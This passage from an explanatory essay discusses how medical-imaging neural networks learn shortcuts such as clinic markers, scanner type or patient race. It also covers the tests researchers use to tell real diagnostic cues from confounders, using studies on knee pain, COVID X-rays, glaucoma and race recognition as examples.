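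The researchers built a new test by editing the objects in the model's input. If the correct answer to a question was "cat", they changed the cat to a dog or a bird, kept the question the same, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. The same type of model scored 16.3% on this test, but 64.4% when they inserted the missing information during training. With the objects unedited, the two versions scored almost the same, at 40.1% and 41.7%, so an ordinary test would have hidden most of the difference.

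Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, applied a similar idea to image classification. They put pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that usually matched the clothing, or a tint over the whole image. After training, they showed the networks the clothing alone and the shortcut alone, and calculated:

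preference = accuracy on clothing alone − accuracy on shortcut alone

A network that is 70% accurate on the clothing and 30% accurate on the shortcut has a preference of 40 points. A negative value means the network predicts better from the shortcut alone than from the clothing.

The researchers compared heat-map penalties with extra training on images that showed only the clothing. The penalties increased the share of the heat map inside the mask by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the shortcut became random. The clothing-only images raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points and also made the networks rely more on the clothing. The accuracy gains are biased upward for every method, because the researchers chose each method's strength by its accuracy on the same test.

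The clothing-only images worked best against the corner square and against backgrounds that nearly always matched the clothing. They helped less with the tint, which covered the clothing too. When the training images had no shortcut, none of the methods made much difference.

### Keeping the shortcut and losing the real cue

A heat-map penalty that uses a lung mask can do more harm than a merely weak penalty, which would leave both outside cues in place and do little good or harm. Suppose, as an invented example, that a network's score for pneumonia rises by 4 times the brightness of the metal token, measured from 0 to 1, but stops rising once the brightness reaches 0.5. The score also rises by 0.2 for each unit of the faint change outside the lungs, with no upper limit.

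On a film with a token at 0.9 and one unit of the faint change, the two cues compare as follows.

| Outside cue | Effect of removing it | Gradient | Squared gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal token (shortcut) | Score falls by 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Faint change (real) | Score falls by 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The token has ten times the effect of the faint change, but its gradient is zero because making it slightly brighter or dimmer would not alter the score. A penalty on squared gradients therefore discourages only the faint change, which is the real cue. If training shrinks the weight on that cue to zero, the heat map will show nothing outside the lungs, but the token will still add 2 to the score.

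Ghitu and colleagues report about 20% fewer test errors with their neighbourhood penalty than with earlier methods. The penalty could catch the token if the neighbourhood includes brightnesses below 0.5, and it would also suppress the faint change.

Engineers who accept the loss of outside cues in return for protection should therefore test whether the protection works, because a clean heat map isn't enough to show that it does. They can paint out the token on test films, or swap it for another hospital's, and see whether the predictions change.

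## How to tell a real unexpected cue from a shortcut

The X-rays in the knee-pain study came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American research project. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) used the same collection to train networks to predict whether a patient avoids beer and whether a patient avoids refried beans, neither of which should be detectable from a knee X-ray. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

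Both teams used the ResNet-18 network design, and both networks found patterns that no expert had pointed out. The first team concluded that knees contain physical causes of pain that the standard grade misses, while the second concluded that such claims need much stronger proof.

### Beer, beans and the clinic

Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that the dataset had over 25,000 X-rays. The labels came from surveys of the patients' diets. Hill and colleagues traced the predictions to several confounders. A confounder is a factor linked to both the image and the label, which makes the two correlate even though neither affects the other. The confounders included the patient's race, sex and city and the model of the X-ray machine, according to NHPR's *Dartmouth study shows AI could be ‘double-edged sword’ in medical research* (2024).

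Differences between clinics alone could produce a result of this size. Suppose two equally large clinics supply the X-rays, and 30% of patients avoid beans at the first and 60% at the second. A network that recognised only the clinic would have an AUC of about 0.65. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a network that identified the clinical centre behind these X-rays with over 95% accuracy. They also found that patients and their outcomes differed significantly between centres.

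ZME Science gives similar figures from the beer study: 98.7% for sex, 98.2% for the clinic and 92.1% for race. It calls these accuracies, but it also uses that word for the study's AUCs, so these figures may be AUCs too.

The researchers' attempts to remove the confounders were only marginally successful, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. When the researchers removed differences between clinics or manufacturers, the networks picked up other patterns, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. The networks could also learn to predict the year of the X-ray.

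The predictions were not due to chance, and some of the cues may have been anatomical. If men drink more beer than women, a network can predict beer drinking from the features that distinguish a man's knee from a woman's. This cue might work at other hospitals too, but it is not evidence that beer affects the knee. An unexpected cue counts as a discovery about a disease only if it adds information about that disease beyond what the clinic, the machine and basic facts about the patient provide.

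A bright area around the joint on a heat map would not show that a network had found a real cue rather than a shortcut. The network for refried beans also came with heat maps, which *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* calls spurious.

### Finding disease without the lungs

If a network detects lung disease when the lungs are hidden, the obvious explanation seems to be a shortcut. Sourget and colleagues tested this by training five sets of networks. One set was trained on whole chest X-rays, two on X-rays with the lungs blacked out, and two on X-rays showing only the lungs. In each pair, one set used the outline of the lungs and the other used a box around them.

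All five could detect disease when the test images were covered in the same way as the training images. For fluid around the lungs, the AUCs ranged from 0.85 to 0.93. Pneumonia was harder, but networks trained with a box over the lungs still reached 0.74. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the camera view scored 0.72 for fluid and 0.60 for pneumonia, so these facts could account for some, but not all, of the networks' success.

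The networks trained on whole X-rays also did better with the lungs hidden than with everything else hidden. When only the area inside the exact outline of the lungs was visible, their scores for three of the five conditions were close to guessing or below it. This comparison may understate how much the networks relied on the lungs, because hiding everything else changed their internal summaries of the images more than hiding the lungs did. Similarity to the summaries of the original images was 0.76 with the lungs alone and 0.90 without them, where 1 means identical. Scores rose a good deal when the visible area was a box that included some of the tissue around the lungs.

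The networks could have been using shortcuts at the edges of the film. They could also have been using real signs, either known ones outside the lung outline, such as an enlarged heart or fluid, or ones that nobody has described.

Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to look for the five conditions in 75 X-rays covered in various ways. The images without lungs contained 35 cases, and the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart, which the outline had left in view. Sourget and colleagues take the result as evidence of shortcuts. It makes known signs a less likely explanation, but a resident would also miss a real sign that no doctor has learned to see.

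They then tested the networks on 22,004 whole X-rays from the NIH. Networks trained without the lungs had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.63, as one would expect if they had learned shortcuts specific to the first collection. But networks trained on the lungs alone did little better, at 0.51 to 0.67, and those trained on whole X-rays scored 0.56 to 0.72. The networks trained on covered X-rays had also not been trained on whole ones, which may have lowered their scores.

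The researchers repeated the experiment with glaucoma, using 1,345 photographs of the eye, and the results looked much more reassuring. Networks given only the optic disc had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.68 for the whole photograph and 0.58 for photographs without the disc. This suggests that the networks used the disc as doctors do, by comparing its size with that of the hollow at its centre.

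A further test cast doubt on this. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in the photographs with glaucoma but not in the healthy ones, the AUC of the disc-only networks rose to 1.0. The networks were apparently using a larger visible area as a sign of disease, although disc size alone does not indicate glaucoma. Doctors can make a similar mistake, which could lead to worse diagnoses for some groups because disc size varies between populations. Covering the rest of the eye could not have exposed this shortcut, because it was in the area doctors examine.

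### A shortcut that works at the next hospital

Testing a network on X-rays from another hospital is the usual check for shortcuts. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) shows both the value and the limits of this check. Early in the pandemic, many researchers got their Covid X-rays from one source and their non-Covid X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt a typical training set from 408 Covid X-rays, collected from publications and websites, and 112,120 X-rays from the NIH. When they tested their networks on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance.

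The researchers checked whether something other than shortcuts could explain the loss. Simpler networks did no better at the new hospitals. Some of the Valencia patients had tested positive in a laboratory but might have had no visible signs on their X-rays. The loss remained when the researchers counted as positive only the X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of Covid.

The researchers then edited the images. Replacing the left or right marker on an X-ray with one typical of the Covid source raised the predicted odds of Covid, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of the film also raised the predicted odds, because the two sources had positioned patients differently.

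The half of the performance that remained in Valencia may not have come from signs of Covid either. Both collections had the same difference in positioning, and networks could recognise a patient's sex and the camera view in both. If 65% of Covid patients and 50% of other patients were men at each of two hospitals, a network that recognised only sex would have an AUC of 0.575 at both. Its performance would not drop at the second hospital, even though it had learned nothing about Covid.

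Choosing training images more carefully did not solve the problem. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on the Valencia X-rays, where the images with and without Covid came from the same region. These networks again did well on new images from the Valencia collection and poorly on images from the other collection.

### Recognising a patient's race

Radiologists generally believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. The networks reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, and their performance held up on images from other hospitals.

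The researchers looked for the cue and could not identify it. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Removing bone density information made little difference. The networks still did better than chance on images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels, and in most cases they did almost as well with one ninth of an X-ray as with the whole. They could also recognise race from the lungs alone or from everything except the lungs, so a lung mask would not prevent a network from using the cue.

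A network that recognises race could, for example, learn to repeat a hospital's past failures to diagnose Black patients, and a radiologist checking its work would not notice the reason. Showing that networks do this is harder. In an earlier version of the study, *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) took a network trained to detect disease, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained that layer to predict race, which it did with an AUC of 0.86. The network's internal numbers therefore contained information about race, but this does not show that the network used it to detect disease. Networks trained to diagnose a single disease encode race about as strongly as a network trained only on everyday photographs, whose training gave it no reason to encode race.

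Gichoya and colleagues argued that their networks did not depend on local differences in how hospitals take images, because the results held elsewhere. But *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that how technicians take the X-rays does influence recognition, and that correcting for this reduces bias in missed diagnoses. Both findings can be true if many hospitals share the same differences in practice.

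MIT News (2024) reports that the networks best at predicting race, sex and age also have the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups. This suggests that they use those characteristics as shortcuts, although something else could explain the link. Differences in missed diagnoses between Black and other patients tend to disappear when researchers account for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

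### A sequence of tests

Researchers who find an unexpected cue can subject it to a series of tests, beginning with those that need no new patients.

Researchers can test for a shortcut by training a second model to predict the disease only from recorded facts such as age, sex, clinic and camera view. If this model does as well as the network, there is no evidence that the image adds anything. If the network does better, the extra accuracy could still come from facts that nobody recorded, such as income or diet. A stricter test is to add the network's score to the second model and see whether predictions improve. When a network predicted heart attacks from eye photographs, adding its score to a standard risk calculator did not improve the calculator's predictions.

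Hiding parts of the image and retraining the network shows where the information is but not what it is, as the optic discs demonstrate. This method can also fail to locate a cue that several regions share, because the network can still find it in whatever remains visible.

One test is to train a network to predict the suspected confounder, such as the clinic, from the image. If a well-trained network cannot recognise the clinic, then the clinic is an unlikely explanation. Recognising it is much weaker evidence that the clinic is the explanation. Hill and colleagues, as quoted by Health Imaging, say that learning to spot a variable "merely establishes potential" for using it in another task. Since networks can recognise sex, race, clinic and the year an X-ray was taken, nearly every medical network will fail this test, including those that have found a real cue.

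The next step is to test whether the cue still predicts the disease among patients who share the suspected confounder, such as women X-rayed on the same machine. *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (2018) examined which facts about patients and hospitals a network could detect in X-rays, and whether those facts contributed to its fracture predictions. According to *Who Is the Surgeon Now*, the network's performance collapsed once the groups with and without fractures were alike in these respects.

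This is a much stronger test than recognising the confounder, but it works only for confounders that someone recorded. The groups being compared also quickly become too small. Dividing people by two sexes, five clinics, four age bands and three weight bands creates 120 groups, so the 1,295 test patients in the knee-pain study would average about 11 per group. The test can also reject a real cue. Very ill patients often have their X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine, so comparing only patients X-rayed with the same type of machine removes some of the difference in illness that the network should detect.

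Testing a cue at other hospitals shows whether it is useful there, but a cue that works may still be a shortcut that the hospitals share. The most informative hospitals are those where the suspected confounder is related differently to the disease, for example where Covid is more common among women. Choosing them requires some idea of what the shortcut might be.

A network trained on doctors' diagnoses may have learned only the doctors' habits. This is less likely if its score also predicts what later happens to patients, such as death or further joint damage. But age and poverty predict later outcomes too. The asthma rule also predicted outcomes, but using it to guide treatment would have been dangerous.

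The earlier tests don't necessarily show what the cue looks like, but generating altered images can. DeGrave and colleagues trained a generator to turn X-rays without Covid into convincing X-rays with it, and the reverse. The generator made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but it also changed the markers, annotations and edges of the film. Nobody had to name these features in advance, so the method can show an expert both shortcuts and unexpected cues.

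Other programs make a change that the user requests. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes one that adds a named condition to a real chest X-ray. A radiologist and a radiology resident judged 800 edited images. They rated about 93% as realistic, and for six of the eight conditions tested, they saw the requested finding in 89% to 99% of images. When the researchers used the program to test existing networks, adding one condition usually also raised the networks' predictions for the others, which suggests that the networks used signs of one illness as shortcuts for another.

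The edits sometimes changed more than intended, however. The readers saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images to which the program had added some other condition, and in 92% of those with added fluid in the lungs, so some of the networks' apparent mistakes may have been correct. Training a network on edited images as well as real ones raised its AUC for pneumonia from 0.678 to 0.746 on new NIH films, but only from 0.664 to 0.675 on films from PadChest. The network also learned to underestimate one condition when another was present, because each edit had added only one.

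A program that needs a written request cannot add a sign that has no name, so it is more useful for checking a suspected cue than for discovering one. Small signs are also difficult to generate. Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, could exaggerate or reduce an enlarged heart but had trouble with smaller abnormalities. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) reports a method that reverses a network's classification with far smaller changes than leading generators make. This should make it easier for an expert to see which change mattered, although the expert still has to decide whether it is a sign of disease.

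In a **prospective randomised trial**, researchers choose at random which patients' doctors see the network's score, then compare how the two groups of patients fare. Only this test measures whether using the cue helps patients. It does not identify the cue, and a benefit at the trial hospitals might not carry over to hospitals with different machines or patients. Trials are also slow and expensive, so the earlier tests can help researchers decide which cues to try in one.

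### What the knee-pain study has passed

The knee-pain researchers ran several of these tests, and their evidence is much stronger than a high AUC alone.

| Test | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patient data | Adjusted for clinic, age, sex, weight, past injuries, smoking, drinking and other facts | Each point of predicted pain score went with 0.77 points of reported score, down from 0.94 |
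| Covering regions | Hid one part of the X-ray at a time | The predictions depended mainly on the joint |
| Within groups | Compared patients in the same weight band, and in the same racial, income or education group | The network predicted pain better than the standard grade in every group |
| New sites | Trained on four of the five clinics and tested on the fifth, for each clinic in turn | The network explained 13% of the variance in pain, against 10% for the grade |
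| Later outcomes | Compared patients who had equal pain at the start | A score worse by one standard deviation went with 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at follow-up |

The clinic therefore probably doesn't explain most of the result, even though a network can recognise which clinic an X-ray came from. Recognising the clinic cannot help to rank patients who all attend the same one. On the clinics left out of training, the network's predictions also accounted for an average of 31% of the racial gap in pain, compared with 7% for the standard grade. All five clinics belonged to one research project, though, so their X-rays were probably more alike than those from unrelated hospitals. The researchers call for tests in independent populations.

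The network's score also predicted which knees would get worse on the standard scale, after adjustment for their starting grade. Beer drinking or the brand of X-ray machine would not obviously explain this, but body weight and age could contribute.

Race is a harder problem. Banerjee and colleagues describe the knee-pain network as unable to identify race, but the knee-pain researchers published a different check. They showed that the network still predicted pain after they adjusted for race, income and education, and also within each group. This proves that the network had not learned race alone, but race could still have contributed to the main result.

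Suppose the network had learned to recognise Black patients and lowered each one's predicted score by 3 points, because Black patients in the training data reported more pain. The order of the knees within each racial group would not change, so the network would pass the researchers' check. But to calculate how much of the racial gap the score explains, the equation multiplies the difference between the two groups' average scores by the weight on severity, which was probably between 0.83 and 0.94. The network would therefore appear to explain another 2.5 to 2.8 points of the 10.6-point gap, even though the reduction reflects nothing about the knee.

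This objection is weaker for the network trained without any Black patients, which had no chance to learn that Black patients report more pain. It still explained about 21% of the gap, which is hard to attribute to race. The networks trained with Black patients explained about 44%. The difference could come from physical signs that are more common among Black patients, as the researchers believe, or from recognising race. A reduction of about 3 points would account for the whole difference.

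Training a network only on Black patients would help separate a real cue from a shortcut. The network could still learn signs that are common among them, but it could not learn to lower their scores as a group, because it would see no one else. Researchers could compare it with a network trained on an equal number of other patients. The data used to develop the original network included about 490 Black patients, which may be too few for a clear answer.

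The MRI results also leave it unclear whether the network found real damage in the joint. For the 22% of observations that had an MRI scan, the network's score explained 52% of the racial gap, while radiologists' readings of the scans explained 2%. MRI shows cartilage and other soft tissue that an X-ray does not, so if the network had found damage, one might expect the MRI readings to explain more of the gap. Those readings may leave out the same signs as the X-ray grade, or the network may be responding partly to something other than damage.

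To help identify the cue, a generator could alter knee X-rays until the network predicted more pain, and radiologists could describe what had changed. If they saw a change in the bone or joint space, they could measure it in real X-rays from other hospitals and test whether it predicts pain without the network. If the generator mainly altered the edges of the film or its overall contrast, it would be more likely that the network was using a shortcut.

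A trial would then have to test whether the score improves treatment. It could enrol patients with severe pain but a low standard grade, whom surgeons may currently be less likely to consider for a knee replacement. Surgeons would see the network's score for a random half of them, and researchers would compare pain in the two halves a year or more later.
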